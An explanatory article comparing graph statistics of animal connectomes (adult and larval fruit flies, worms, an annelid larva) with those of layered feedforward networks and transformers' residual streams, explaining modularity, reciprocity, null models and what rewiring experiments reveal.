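# Residual streams and layered feedforward topology compared with recurrent biological wiring: what graph statistics can say about transformers

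## What are the graphs of a brain, a feedforward network and a transformer?

Network neuroscience treats a nervous system as a graph, which is a set of points with lines between some of them. The points can be single nerve cells or whole brain regions, and the complete map of points and lines is called a connectome. Researchers describe connectomes with statistics, such as the probability that a cell receiving a connection from another cell also connects back to it, or a score for how clearly the cells fall into groups.

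The same arithmetic works on any graph, and artificial neural networks are easy to draw as graphs. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) did this for transformers, the networks behind large language models. They put attention heads (a kind of unit inside the model, explained below) where a neuroscientist would put brain regions, then searched for groups among the heads. They borrow only the methods and don't claim that transformers work as brains do. This leaves open whether a statistic that means something for a fly's brain also means something for a language model. It may reflect something the model learned, or it may reflect how engineers laid the model out, in which case an untrained copy would score about the same.

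### Nodes, edges and loops

Suppose a graph has four nodes, numbered 1 to 4, with edges from 1 to 2, from 1 to 3, from 2 to 4 and from 3 to 4. The edges are directed, so an edge from 1 to 2 does not imply one from 2 to 1. Each edge has a weight, which is 3 for the edge from 1 to 2 and 1 for the rest. The adjacency matrix A is a table of numbers that describes the whole graph. Its entry Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge from i to j, or zero if there is no edge, so A₁₂ = 3 and A₂₁ = 0. In an undirected graph, Aᵢⱼ and Aⱼᵢ are always equal.

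A node's degree is the number of edges that touch it. In a directed graph, a node's in-degree is the number of arrows arriving and its out-degree is the number leaving. Node 1 has in-degree 0 and out-degree 2, while node 4 has in-degree 2 and out-degree 0. In a weighted graph, one usually adds up the weights instead of counting edges, which gives node 1 a weighted out-degree of 4.

Every route along the arrows in this graph ends at node 4, and none returns to its starting node. A directed graph in which no route returns to its starting node is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. The nodes of a DAG can always be listed in an order that makes every arrow point forward, as the numbering does here. Adding an arrow from 4 back to 1 would create a cycle, so the graph would no longer be a DAG, and every node could reach every other.

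### The connectome

Choosing the nodes and edges for a fly's brain seems easy. A neuron is a separate cell, and a synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, is visible under an electron microscope. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) represents each neuron as a node and the synapses from one neuron to another as a directed edge, weighted by the number of synapses. The resulting graph has 127,978 nodes and 2,613,129 edges, with an average of about 12.6 synapses per edge. It has loops throughout, although only about one in 6,000 of the possible connections exists.

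In their review *Connectomes*, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) call neurons and synapses an "obvious set of nodes and edges", but describe the graph abstraction as "powerful but lossy". Synapse count serves as a proxy for connection strength, but the relation between the two is poorly understood and may not be linear. The count also doesn't distinguish excitation from inhibition, so an edge with a high count may be strongly inhibitory. Reconstructions of chemical synapses omit direct electrical contacts between cells and everything that changes from moment to moment.

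Researchers must also choose how many synapses count as a connection. Software found the fly's synapses, and since no one had proofread them by hand, Lin and colleagues dropped every connection with fewer than five. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, a companion paper on the same map, calls that threshold "reasonable but arbitrary" because the distribution of synapse counts has no dip that would mark a natural place to cut. Lin and colleagues found that reciprocity (the two-way probability mentioned above) and clustering hardly change with the threshold. Kyllmann and Keesey warn that several other summaries do change, both with the threshold and with the decision to merge neurons of one cell type into a single node. So a connectome involves choices too, but anatomy limits them, since it is clear that edges should consist of synapses even if the number required is debatable.

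### The feedforward network

The simplest artificial network is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, whose units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. It then passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights.

The graph has a node for each unit and an edge for each weight. A network with 784 inputs, 100 units in the middle and 10 outputs has 894 nodes and 784 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 79,400 edges. The edges have signs as well as sizes and, unlike in the fly, the weight is the number that the network multiplies by. The network is strictly layered, which means that every edge runs from one layer to the next. No edge runs backwards, links two units in the same layer or skips a layer. The four-node graph above is also strictly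 layered, with layers of one, two and one units.

An absent edge means different things in a fly brain and an MLP. Two fly neurons without a synapse between them might have had one, if their shapes and positions allowed it, whereas the designer of an MLP rules out edges between units in the same layer before training starts.

### The transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up each token in a learned table to get a vector, or list of numbers, called the token's embedding. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use as a test case, this vector has 768 entries. The model then applies a series of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small, each made of a set of attention heads followed by an MLP. After the last layer, it converts the vector at each position into a score for every possible next token.

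Diagrams of this usually show a stack of layers, much like an MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, proposed a mathematically equivalent picture that has become the standard one in interpretability. Its starting point is that a transformer layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it. Each token position therefore has a running total, the residual stream, and at position i the stream that arrives at a given layer is

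xᵢ = eᵢ + Σ_c Δ_c(i)

Here eᵢ is the embedding of the token at position i (in GPT-2 it also includes a vector that encodes the position), the sum runs over every component c in the earlier layers, and Δ_c(i) is the vector that component c added at that position. The stream does no processing of its own, and components "read" it by multiplying it by a matrix and "write" to it by adding a vector.

The components are of two kinds. An attention head moves information between positions. For each position i, it compares a "query" vector read from the stream at i with a "key" vector read from the stream at i and at each earlier position, which gives an attention weight for each of these positions. It then reads a "value" vector at each of them, averages the values using the weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at i. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, twelve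 in each of its twelve layers.

An MLP neuron reads from and writes to the stream at a single position. It takes the dot product of the stream with its input vector, applies a nonlinear function, and adds its output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. A layer typically has four times as many of these neurons as the stream has dimensions. GPT-2 small has 3,072 per layer and 36,864 in total.

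Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the embedding is (1, 0). A head adds (0, 2) and a neuron adds (−1, 0), so the stream becomes (0, 2). A later neuron with input vector (0, 1) gets the value 2, all of it from the head. A later neuron with input vector (1, 0) gets zero, because the earlier neuron cancelled the embedding. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such cancellation in real models and suggested that some components clear space in the stream for others.

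These components have no direct connections like the weights that join units in an MLP. A head in layer 2 and a neuron in layer 9 share only a vector, to which hundreds of other components may have added in between. Because the writes add up, any component can in principle affect any later one. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) accordingly treat the model as a DAG with edges between non-adjacent layers.

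Current work uses the stream equation largely as Elhage and colleagues wrote it. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, treats it as an exact decomposition of the input to every head and neuron, and uses it to map possible connections. One complication is that real models rescale the stream before each read, a step known as layer normalisation. Elhage and colleagues ignored this step, reasoning that it can be merged into the neighbouring weights apart from a variable scaling factor. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed? (2026)*, which states the equation as a formal proposition, also assumes that normalisation has been absorbed into the weights.

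The other, newer complication is that some designs, known as hyper-connections, have several parallel streams and mix them as the model runs. According to *xHC (2026)*, which proposes one such design, the single stream has remained largely unchanged while other parts of language models advanced quickly. But *GHC (2026)* names several recent large models that use a simplified variant without mixing. Each stream in that variant is still a sum of writes, with every write scaled separately for each stream, so the equation only becomes slightly longer, whereas mixing requires larger changes to it.

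### Communities and modularity

Of the statistics that have crossed over from neuroscience, the one that needs the most explanation is modularity. It belongs to community detection, the search for groups of nodes with strong connections among themselves. Fortunato and Newman (2022), in *20 years of network community detection*, trace early work on the problem to the sociology of the 1980s. Strong compared with what, though? Modularity answers this by comparing the edges inside each group with the number that chance would put there. For an undirected graph, in the form that Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, use, it is

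Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m] δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Aᵢⱼ is again the weight of the edge between i and j, and kᵢ is the weighted degree of node i. The total edge weight is m, and the degrees sum to 2m because each edge has two ends. The community of node i is cᵢ, and δ(cᵢ, cⱼ) is 1 if i and j are in the same community and 0 otherwise, so the sum includes only pairs within a community.

The remaining term, kᵢkⱼ/2m, is the number of edges expected between nodes i and j by chance. If every edge were cut in half and the loose ends rejoined at random, each of node i's kᵢ ends would meet one of node j's with probability of about kⱼ/2m. A randomised graph used as a baseline is called a null model. This one, the configuration model, keeps the degree of every node but otherwise connects nodes at random.

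Two triangles joined by a single edge show how the formula works. The first triangle has corners a, b and c, the second has corners d, e and f, and the joining edge runs from c to d. There are seven edges, so 2m = 14. Nodes c and d have degree 3 and the others have degree 2, so the degrees in each triangle add up to 7. If each triangle is a community, the sum counts each of its three internal edges from both ends, so the A terms add up to 6 per triangle and 12 in total. The chance terms add up to 7 × 7/14 = 3.5 per triangle and 7 in total, so Q = (12 − 7)/14 = 5/14, or about 0.36. This is the difference between the fraction of edges that lie inside communities, six sevenths, and the half that the null model expects.

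Other divisions of the same graph give a lower Q. Moving c into the second group lowers it to 0.12. Putting each node in its own community gives −0.17, and putting all six in one community gives exactly 0, as it would for any graph.

A large graph has too many divisions to try them all, and finding the best one is computationally intractable in general. The usual shortcut is the Louvain method, which Blondel and colleagues introduced in that 2008 paper. It starts with every node in its own community, then goes through the nodes in turn, moving each to the neighbouring community that raises Q the most, if any does. In the example, once {a, b, c} and {e, f} have formed, moving node d into the first group would change Q by −0.07 and moving it into the second by +0.16, so it joins the second. When no single move raises Q any further, the algorithm shrinks each community to one node, adds up the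 edge weights between communities, and starts again on the smaller graph. Here it stops at the two triangles, because merging them would lower Q from 0.36 to 0.

The method is fast, and it can find groups that exist independently of the graph. Blondel and colleagues ran it on the calls between 2.6 million customers of a Belgian mobile phone company. It found 36 communities of more than 10,000 members each, and in all but one of them over 85% of the members had declared the same language, although the method did not use language data.

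A high Q alone is much weaker evidence. In a retrospective under the same title, Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte (2023) note that maximising modularity finds communities even in random graphs, because there are so many possible divisions that some will look good by chance. Maximising modularity also favours communities of a particular scale. The 2008 paper discusses a ring of 30 cliques, each made of five fully connected nodes and joined to the next by a single edge. Treating each clique as a community is the obvious division and gives a Q of 0.876, but merging neighbouring cliques in pairs gives 0.888, so maximising Q fails to recover the 30 cliques. Researchers can shift the scale by multiplying the chance term by a constant, but they then have to choose the constant.

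Null models are therefore used twice, once inside the modularity formula and once to judge its result. Li and colleagues, for instance, randomly rewire their graph of attention heads while keeping the number of edges at each head, run Louvain again and compare the modularity of the real graph with that of the rewired ones. The value of this comparison depends on the rewiring. According to the 2023 retrospective, the choice of null model "should depend on the mechanisms that constrain the formation of edges". *Robust Detection of Dynamic Community Structure in Networks (2012)* recommends the usual null model particularly for networks in which any pair of nodes could in theory connect, which is not the case in a strictly layered network.

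### Choosing what counts as a node

Before computing graph statistics for a transformer, researchers have to choose what counts as a node and an edge. There are several ways to do this, and the choice can determine the answer. A connectome, by contrast, has a natural set of nodes and edges, even though it leaves out some information about the brain.

Li and Subramani give the clearest demonstration, although their subject is circuits and not communities. A circuit is the small part of a model that is responsible for some behaviour. They extracted circuits for six tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five language models, and did it twice. The first time, the nodes were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, between 234 and 1,188 of them per model. For a typical task, about 89% of the circuit for any one example consisted of nodes that recurred in at least half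 of the examples. But the circuits were not specific: disabling a task's own circuit cost it only 0.7 percentage points more accuracy than disabling another task's. The second time, the nodes were individual MLP neurons, between 229,376 and 350,208 per model, and both findings flipped. Recurrence fell to about 4%, while a task now suffered far more from the loss of its own circuit than from the loss of another's. (These figures come from one of two methods they used for scoring nodes. The other gave the same pattern, with a somewhat larger gap of 5.4 points in the first case.)

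So whether a task has its own machinery in these models depends on what one counts as a part. Some of the difference may arise because the finer set of nodes leaves out the attention heads, and not because it is finer. Either way, it is hard to compare a transformer with a fly's brain, because there is no more reason to treat one set of nodes as the model's "neurons" than the other.

The definition of an edge isn't settled either. Researchers can compute edges from the weights, by measuring how much one component reads the directions that another writes, or from activity, by checking which components are active on the same tokens. Li and colleagues do both for the same heads. They don't expect the two graphs to match, and they treat the correlation between them as a separate statistic.

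## How recurrent are nervous systems, and what do their graph statistics explain?

Researchers have less freedom in choosing the nodes and edges of a connectome than those of an artificial network, so connectome statistics are a natural standard for judging those of artificial networks. The most obvious difference is that nervous systems are recurrent, meaning signals can travel in loops. But recurrence covers several measurable properties, and a brain can score very high on one and modestly on another. Most of the scores also depend on which random graph researchers use as the baseline.

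### Loops in the adult fly brain

The broadest measure of recurrence is the size of the largest strongly connected component, a set of nodes in which each can reach every other by following the arrows. In a DAG every such component is a single node, since two nodes that could reach each other would lie on a cycle. Lin and colleagues found that 93.3% of the neurons in their map of the adult fly brain belong to one strongly connected component. The shortest path between two of these neurons averages 4.42 steps and is never longer than 13. Ignoring the direction of the connections makes little difference. The largest connected set grows to 98.8% of neurons, and the average path shortens to 3.91 steps. In a mostly feedforward network, following the arrows would reach far fewer neurons, and by longer routes.

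The component is also hard to break up. When Lin and colleagues deleted neurons in batches, starting with the most connected, it held together until about 60% of all neurons were gone. It then split into the left and right halves of the brain.

Random wiring would put even more than 93.3% of neurons in the giant strongly connected component. The average neuron has about 20 incoming connections, and if these were assigned at random, a given neuron would have roughly a one in 700 million chance of receiving none. The chance of having no outgoing connections would be similarly small, so practically the whole brain would form one component. The fly falls slightly short of this because its connections are unevenly distributed. A giant strongly connected component therefore rules out a feedforward network, but it doesn't show that the brain has more loops than random wiring would produce.

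Reciprocity, the probability that a connection is returned, is better evidence of that. In the fly it is 0.138. To find out whether this is high, Lin and colleagues compared the fly with several kinds of random graph. The simplest, the Erdős–Rényi graph, keeps only the number of neurons and connections and makes every possible connection equally likely. The configuration model also keeps each neuron's in-degree and out-degree. They built it by repeatedly picking two connections, say a to b and c to d, and swapping their targets to get a to d and c to b, unless the swap would duplicate a connection or join a neuron to itself.

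Neither graph accounts for distance, although the 3% of neuron pairs with branches within 50 micrometres of each other make 71% of the connections. Two neurons close enough to connect in one direction are often close enough to connect in the other, so distance alone should produce some reciprocity. Lin and colleagues therefore added a distance model, which has one connection probability for pairs within 50 micrometres and a lower one for all other pairs. They measured distance from the average position of one neuron's outgoing synapses to the average position of the other's incoming synapses. Their final baseline, here called the region model, keeps every neuron's degrees and the density of connections within and between 78 anatomical regions of the brain.

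The table shows the results, along with the clustering coefficient, which is the probability that two neighbours of a neuron are connected in either direction. The values for the random graphs follow from the ratios Lin and colleagues give.

| Graph | What it keeps from the fly | Reciprocity | Clustering coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fly brain | – | 0.138 | 0.046 |
| Erdős–Rényi | number of neurons and connections | 0.00016 | 0.0003 |
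| Configuration model | each neuron's degrees | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Distance model | preference for nearby neurons | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Region model | degrees, and density between regions | 0.019 | 0.016 |

The fly's reciprocity is 858 times that of the Erdős–Rényi graph but only about seven times that of the region model. Most of the larger ratio comes from the brain's sparsity, the unequal degrees of its neurons and its division into regions, all of which one could know without examining reciprocal pairs. None of these factors accounts for the remaining sevenfold excess, which is still large.

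Reciprocity also has a plausible function. The most common reciprocal pair joins a neuron that releases acetylcholine, which is excitatory in flies, to one that releases GABA, which is inhibitory. Such pairs are more frequent than expected from how common the two transmitters are among reciprocal connections, while pairs of neurons that excite each other are rarer than expected. Many reciprocal connections may therefore let a neuron excite its own inhibitor, which would keep activity in check.

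Three neurons joined by three one-way connections form either a circle or a feedforward loop, in which a connects to b and c, and b connects to c. Despite its name, a feedforward loop contains no cycle. Six of the eight ways to orient a triangle give a feedforward loop, so random directions would produce three for every circle. Lin and colleagues counted about 4.0 million feedforward loops and 281,000 circles, a ratio of 14 to one. Circles are still more common than in the configuration model, but only because triangles of every kind are. So the fly's wiring has a local direction, even though nearly all of its neurons can reach one another.

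### Small-worldness and the rich club

Two further statistics often appear in descriptions of brains, and both are more fragile than reciprocity. A small-world network is one with high clustering and short paths. To measure this, Lin and colleagues divide the network's clustering coefficient C by that of an Erdős–Rényi graph, and then divide the result by the corresponding ratio for the average path length ℓ:

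S = (C / C_rand) / (ℓ / ℓ_rand) = (0.0463 / 0.0003) / (3.91 / 3.57) ≈ 141

For comparison, they cite values of 98.1 for the internet and 3.21 for the nematode worm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system has 302 neurons. They take the fly's high value to imply "highly effective global communication".

But the worm's neurons are more clustered than the fly's. Their clustering coefficient is 0.284, about six times as high. The worm's small-worldness is low because its network is over 200 times as dense, and a random graph of that density already has a clustering coefficient of about 0.07. Small-worldness therefore tends to rise as networks get sparser, and large networks are usually sparse. The fly's high small-worldness comes entirely from its clustering ratio, since its paths are slightly longer than those in the corresponding random graph. That ratio would be about 3 instead of 144 if the region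 model were the baseline. Rounding also affects the fly's S, which would be about 131 with the ratio of 144 that Lin and colleagues give elsewhere.

A network has a rich club if its well-connected nodes connect to one another more than their degrees would lead one to expect. For each degree d, one removes all neurons with fewer than d connections and calculates the density of what is left:

Φ(d) = M_d / [N_d (N_d − 1)]

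where N_d is the number of remaining neurons and M_d is the number of connections among them. Well-connected neurons will often meet by chance, so Lin and colleagues divided Φ(d) by its average in 100 graphs from the configuration model. They counted a neuron as part of the rich club if its total degree was above 37, the point from which the real graph was at least 1% denser than the random ones. This gave 40,218 neurons, or roughly 30% of the brain.

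Connections within this group are 5.4 times as likely as in the brain as a whole. But the configuration model, whose neurons have the same numbers of connections, reproduces nearly all of this. The excess over that model peaks at 2.76%, at a degree of 75, and disappears by a degree of 93. There is no excess over the region model, which suggests that the rich club reflects how brain regions are connected. The rich club's size also depends on the cut-off. Researchers usually require an excess of several standard deviations, but the random graphs varied so little that even a tiny excess would have met this requirement, so Lin and colleagues chose 1% instead. The worm's rich club has just 11 neurons, 4% of the total, and includes cells already known to command its movements. Lin and colleagues saw no such dominant hubs in the fly, but they warn that the difference in size between the rich clubs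 may come from the cut-offs or from the scale of the two networks.

Comparisons between animals have other problems. Reciprocity is 0.372 in the worm, 0.113 in a piece of a zebrafish larva's hindbrain and 0.088 in a piece of a mouse's visual cortex. Lin and colleagues call the values across species comparable and suggest that evolution may have conserved some features of circuits. However, reciprocity is 44 times what the configuration model predicts in the fly, 5 times in the worm, 2.6 times in the zebrafish and only 1.3 times in the mouse. Clustering in the mouse is only 1.06 times the model's prediction. The zebrafish and mouse samples contain 419 and 111 neurons, cut out of much larger brains, so they may not be representative. The evidence that brains in general are far more reciprocal than their degrees imply comes mainly from a fly and a worm.

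### Which way is forward?

In a layered network, the layers determine which direction is forward. A brain has no such layers, so researchers have to infer the direction from the connections. *The connectome of an insect brain* (Winding, Pedigo et al., 2023) does this for the brain of a fruit fly larva, which has 3,016 neurons (including the sensory neurons that lead into it) and about 548,000 synapses.

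Their signal flow method gives each neuron a score that is high near the senses and low near the outputs that control movement. It assigns scores to keep strongly connected neurons close together and to minimize the total weight of connections running from low scores to high ones. Those connections count as feedback, and the rest are feedforward. Suppose neuron a has ten synapses onto b, b has ten onto c, and c has two onto a. No order makes all three connections point forward, but the order a, b, c leaves only two synapses pointing backwards, so the connection from c to a is feedback.

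The method partly explains why most connections point forward. In any graph, at least half of the weight points forward in either a given order or its reverse, and signal flow is designed to find an order in which more of it does. The differences between kinds of connection are more informative. Neurons mostly send signals through their axons and receive them on their dendrites. Synapses from axon to dendrite make up two thirds of the total and had the highest feedforward share. Synapses from dendrite to axon make up under 2% but had the highest feedback share, and 63% of these connections ran opposite to an ordinary connection between the same two neurons. A graph with one node per neuron cannot show this because it merges the two ends of the cell.

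To measure recurrence over longer distances, Winding and colleagues simulated signals spreading through the brain from one neuron at a time. Each synapse passed the signal on with a probability of 5%, so a connection needed 14 synapses to have a better than even chance of transmitting it. Each neuron could be active only once per run. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each starting neuron, using only connections from axon to dendrite and stopping after five steps. They counted a neuron as reached if the signal got there in most runs. By this measure, 41% of the brain's neurons were recurrent, meaning that they sent a signal back to at least one neuron upstream of them.

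Therianos (2026), in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, analyzed the same larva and found that 2,825 of 3,013 neurons, or 94%, belong to a single strongly connected component. This doesn't conflict with the 41% reported by Winding and colleagues, because the two analyses count different loops. A strongly connected component includes any neuron that lies on some loop, however long the loop and however weak its connections, while Winding and colleagues counted only loops that a signal would probably complete in a few steps.

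Recurrence also varies widely within the brain, which neither figure shows. The larva's dopamine neurons, which provide teaching signals for learning, received signals back from 57% of the neurons they reached. Kenyon cells, which encode the identity of smells and other stimuli in the same learning centre, received signals back from only 0.1%. Parts of the brain are thus nearly feedforward, even beside some of its most recurrent circuits.

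In the larva, every output neuron is at most three steps from a sensory neuron, but most also receive signals from the same sense by longer routes. Neurons that project to the nerve cord, the larva's equivalent of a spinal cord, receive each sense by paths of three different lengths on average. Winding and colleagues compare these multilayer shortcuts to the layer-skipping connections in residual networks, an earlier type of artificial network, and hypothesize that they help a shallow brain do more computation. The shortcuts show that signals can flow in an overall direction through a brain that isn't strictly layered.

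### Grouping neurons

Shortcuts and feedback make it difficult to divide a brain into layers, but researchers can still divide it into groups. Winding and colleagues avoided community detection, which looks for densely connected groups, because they wanted to find types of neuron, and neurons of the same type need not be connected to one another. For example, the larva's olfactory projection neurons carry information about smells in parallel. They have similar inputs and outputs but little need for direct connections to one another, so community detection could fail to group them together.

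Instead, they described each neuron by its pattern of inputs and outputs, compressed this description to ten numbers, and grouped neurons with similar numbers. The procedure splits the brain in two, then splits each part again if two groups fit better than one by a statistical criterion and the part isn't too small. It produced 93 types. Although the method used no information about shape, neurons of the same type also had similar shapes, with an average similarity score of 0.80, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. Grouping neurons this way is relevant to artificial networks because units in the same layer of an MLP have no connections to each other but can still have similar inputs and outputs.

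The larva also has groups of neurons with dense internal connections. Therianos ran the Louvain method on the strongly connected component and got a modularity of 0.499, compared with an average of 0.091 in 1,000 rewired versions, described below. Louvain finds some modularity even in random graphs, but that effect is far too small to explain the gap.

Verasztó, Jasek and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-body connectome of a segmented annelid larva*, used a related algorithm, Leiden, on a three-day-old marine worm, *Platynereis dumerilii*. Their graph has 2,675 nodes and 14,066 connections and covers the whole body, including muscles, glands and the cells whose beating hairs propel the larva. The communities correspond well to functions. One contains the eyes and the circuit that steers the larva by light, another contains the swimming cells and the neurons that coordinate them, and several others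 control muscles. However, the number of communities depends on a resolution setting, and the team chose the setting they thought best matched functional units, so the match is not entirely independent evidence that the division is right.

This larva's wiring has a clear overall direction, which also makes it a counterexample to the idea that brains are recurrent and artificial networks are not. Most nodes with only outgoing connections are sensory neurons, and most with only incoming connections are cells that act on the body, such as muscle cells. The communities that contain most of the sensory neurons lie upstream of those that control movement. Some connections run across this flow, so the network isn't layered. Part of the contrast with the fly comes from which cells researchers include. A muscle cell with no outgoing synapses cannot be on a loop, so including muscles lowers the share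 of nodes in the largest strongly connected component, even if the wiring between neurons is the same.

### What does the exact wiring explain?

These statistics describe structure. To find out what the structure does, researchers can simulate a connectome, rewire it, and see what changes. Rewiring that preserves each neuron's degree, or number of connections, is especially useful because it separates the effects of degree from the effects of which neurons connect to which.

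Therianos simulated the 2,825 neurons of the larva's strongly connected component as a simple network in which each neuron sums its weighted inputs, applies a smooth squashing function and retains part of its previous activity. Therianos did not train the network or adjust individual neurons. The 1,000 rewired versions kept each neuron's in-degree, out-degree and total outgoing weight, and the overall collection of weights. Rewiring destroyed most of the structure that the statistics measure. Reciprocity fell from 0.261 to 0.025, the clustering coefficient from 0.237 to 0.055, and the number of triangles from about 696,000 to 213,000.

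Much of the network's overall behaviour nevertheless stayed the same. One measure, which compares the strongest amplification possible in a single step with the long-run gain, was 1.325 for the real wiring and 1.309 for the rewired versions, against 2.079 for an entirely random network. The match is partly guaranteed, as Therianos notes, because the rewiring preserves a quantity related to this measure. But the number of independent patterns of activity that the network could sustain was also within 1% when all inputs were in use, and that match is not guaranteed. (With only eight independent inputs, the real wiring sustained 37% more.)

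Rewiring did change where signals went. When Therianos fed noise into a small set of input points, 20% of the neurons in the real network became active, compared with 67% in the rewired versions and all of them in the random network. When a stricter rewiring also kept the number of connections between each pair of 18 cell classes, 39% became active. So the classes account for part of the difference, but which specific neurons in each class are connected also matters.

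Therianos disrupted reciprocity, modularity, clustering and the routing of inputs separately, and found that no single one was responsible for confining the activity, even though reciprocity and modularity had fallen sharply. A statistic can therefore be far higher than in any of 1,000 random graphs and still not explain what the network does.

Therianos withdrew a claim that the real wiring in the input zone of the larva's learning centre expands the representation of smells more than rewired versions do. In a simulation, the real wiring had a ratio of 1.535, and the highest ratio among 30 rewired versions was 1.522. But 1.535 was the best of three runs, and their average of 1.420 was well within the range of the rewired versions.

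Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, reports a larger reversal. The experiment trained a model of the fly's visual system, with 45,669 neurons and 1.5 million connections, to identify the direction of a moving edge. When both networks started from parameters trained on the real wiring, the real wiring seemed to learn faster than a random graph, with an error of 0.514 against 0.698 after five training steps. When both started from the same random parameters, the difference in error disappeared. The real network still had slightly lower activity, which might have counted as efficiency, but this difference also disappeared once the random graph had the same degrees as the real network. Across five rewired graphs and three random seeds, the average error was 0.5155 for the real wiring and 0.5172 for the rewired graphs.

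This shows that the original advantage was an artefact, but it is weak evidence that the wiring makes no difference to learning. The networks trained for only five or ten steps. The target is a pair of coordinates on a circle. If the reported error is averaged over the two, as is usual in machine learning software, a network that always output zero would have an error of 0.5, which would mean that neither network had learned anything yet. The rewiring was also incomplete, because Dhiman made 250,000 swaps, each changing two connections, which left at least two thirds of the original wiring in place.

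Of the two studies, Therianos's rewires more thoroughly and gives better evidence that exact wiring matters, at least for the paths that signals take. However, its results come from a simulation, not from measurements of activity in a living larva.

### Signals the graph leaves out

A simulation of this kind can only be as good as its graph, and connectomes have gaps that graph theory cannot fill. One gap is the sign of a connection, meaning whether it excites or inhibits. Software can predict from images which transmitter a neuron releases, with 94% accuracy per neuron in the adult fly. But it often misclassified the fly's roughly 1,600 Kenyon cells, and Lin and colleagues had to correct them by hand. Even a correct prediction may not determine the sign because, as Kyllmann and Keesey point out, the same transmitter can excite or inhibit depending on the receiving cell's receptor. Glutamate,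 for example, does both in the fly.

Some of the wiring may also be noise. The left and right halves of the larva's brain are nearly mirror images, so Winding and colleagues could compare each connection with its counterpart on the other side. Over 95% of connections with ten or more synapses had a counterpart, as did over 80% of those with five or more. But two thirds of all connections have only one or two synapses, and most of these had none. They couldn't tell whether the mismatches were errors in the map or accidents of development. Either way, statistics that count every connection equally, such as reciprocity, give a lot of weight to connections that may not be reproducible even within one animal.

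Neurons can also influence each other without a synapse between them. Some of the chemicals they release, including small proteins called neuropeptides and amines such as dopamine, can spread through the surrounding tissue and affect any cell with a suitable receptor. According to Lin and colleagues, how much this shapes activity in the fly's brain is an open question. Verasztó and colleagues likewise regard nervous systems as having several layers of signalling, synaptic and chemical, but their main graph includes only the synapses. Two neurons that are far apart in such a graph could therefore affect each other directly.

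Neuropeptide signaling is the nearest biological parallel to a transformer's residual stream. Neither a neuron that releases a neuropeptide into the tissue nor an attention head that adds a vector to the stream has a wire to a particular recipient. Which cells respond depends on their receptors, much as the vector's effect on later components depends on the directions they read. The parallel is loose, because neuropeptides take time to spread and become diluted with distance, while every later component at the same position has access to the whole stream at once. Neuropeptide signals also exist alongside synaptic connections, whereas the stream is the only link between a transformer's components.

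## Which graph statistics does a layered feedforward network fix in advance?

Researchers can work out the reciprocity, clustering and several other statistics of a strictly layered network before training starts, whereas they had to map a fly's brain to learn its reciprocity and clustering. For example, if a network has twelve neurons in four layers of three, and each neuron has an edge to every neuron in the next layer, there are nine edges between each pair of neighbouring layers and 27 in total.

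### Loops and path lengths

In a layered feedforward network, every edge runs from one layer to the next. No two neurons connect to each other in both directions, so reciprocity is 0. Longer cycles are also impossible, because a path of k edges always ends k layers above where it started. The network is therefore a directed acyclic graph (DAG), and each of its strongly connected components is a single neuron.

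A random directed graph with 12 nodes and 27 edges contains about a fifth of the 132 possible connections, so its reciprocity would be about 0.2. The layered network's reciprocity is zero, which is strikingly low by comparison, but it would be zero whatever the network's weights were.

Path lengths are almost as predictable. A directed path from layer 1 to layer 3 always has two edges, because no edge skips a layer. The distance between two neurons is therefore the difference between their layer numbers, if a path connects them. In the example, 27 pairs of neurons are one layer apart, 18 are two apart and 9 are three apart, so the average distance is 90/54, or 1.67. Removing edges may shift this average by disconnecting some pairs, but it can't change the distance between neurons that are still connected by a path.

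Csikos (2026), in *A Continuous Multi-Component Measure of Directed Acyclicity (DAG-ness)*, proposes a score from 0 to 1 for how close a directed graph is to being acyclic (a DAG). The score combines four quantities, including the share of edges one must delete to break the loops and the size of the largest strongly connected component. It is useful for networks with a few loops, but every strictly layered network scores exactly 1, whether or not it has been trained.

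### Triangles and skip edges

If edges join only adjacent layers, a layered feedforward network has a clustering coefficient of 0, ignoring edge direction. Every edge connects an odd-numbered layer to an even-numbered one, so the graph is bipartite. Any closed route must cross between these two groups an even number of times, which rules out triangles because they have three edges. Small-worldness is also 0 because clustering is in its numerator. *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons V* (2018) gives zero clustering as a property of feedforward networks in general, but it holds only as long as no edge skips a layer.

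Adding one skip edge from a neuron in layer 1 to a neuron in layer 3 creates three triangles, because both neurons are already connected to all three neurons in layer 2. Without this edge, each of the six neurons in the outer layers has three neighbours, which form three pairs, and each of the six in the middle layers has six neighbours, which form 15. That gives 108 pairs of neighbours, none joined by an edge. Adding the skip edge raises the total to 117. Each triangle accounts for three joined pairs, so the clustering coefficient becomes 9/117, or 0.077.

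The table continues the example with more skip edges. The last column shows the clustering expected in a random graph with the same number of nodes and edges.

| Skip edges | Triangles | Clustering coefficient | Random graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| One, from layer 1 to layer 3 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| All nine from layer 1 to layer 3 | 27 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| All 27 possible | 108 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

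The clustering coefficient rises from 0 to 0.75 without any training, so it reflects the architecture. Even the last network is less clustered than expected by chance, because neurons in the same layer still have no edges between them. The new edges also point forward, so reciprocity stays at 0, every strongly connected component is still a single neuron, and all the triangles are feedforward loops.

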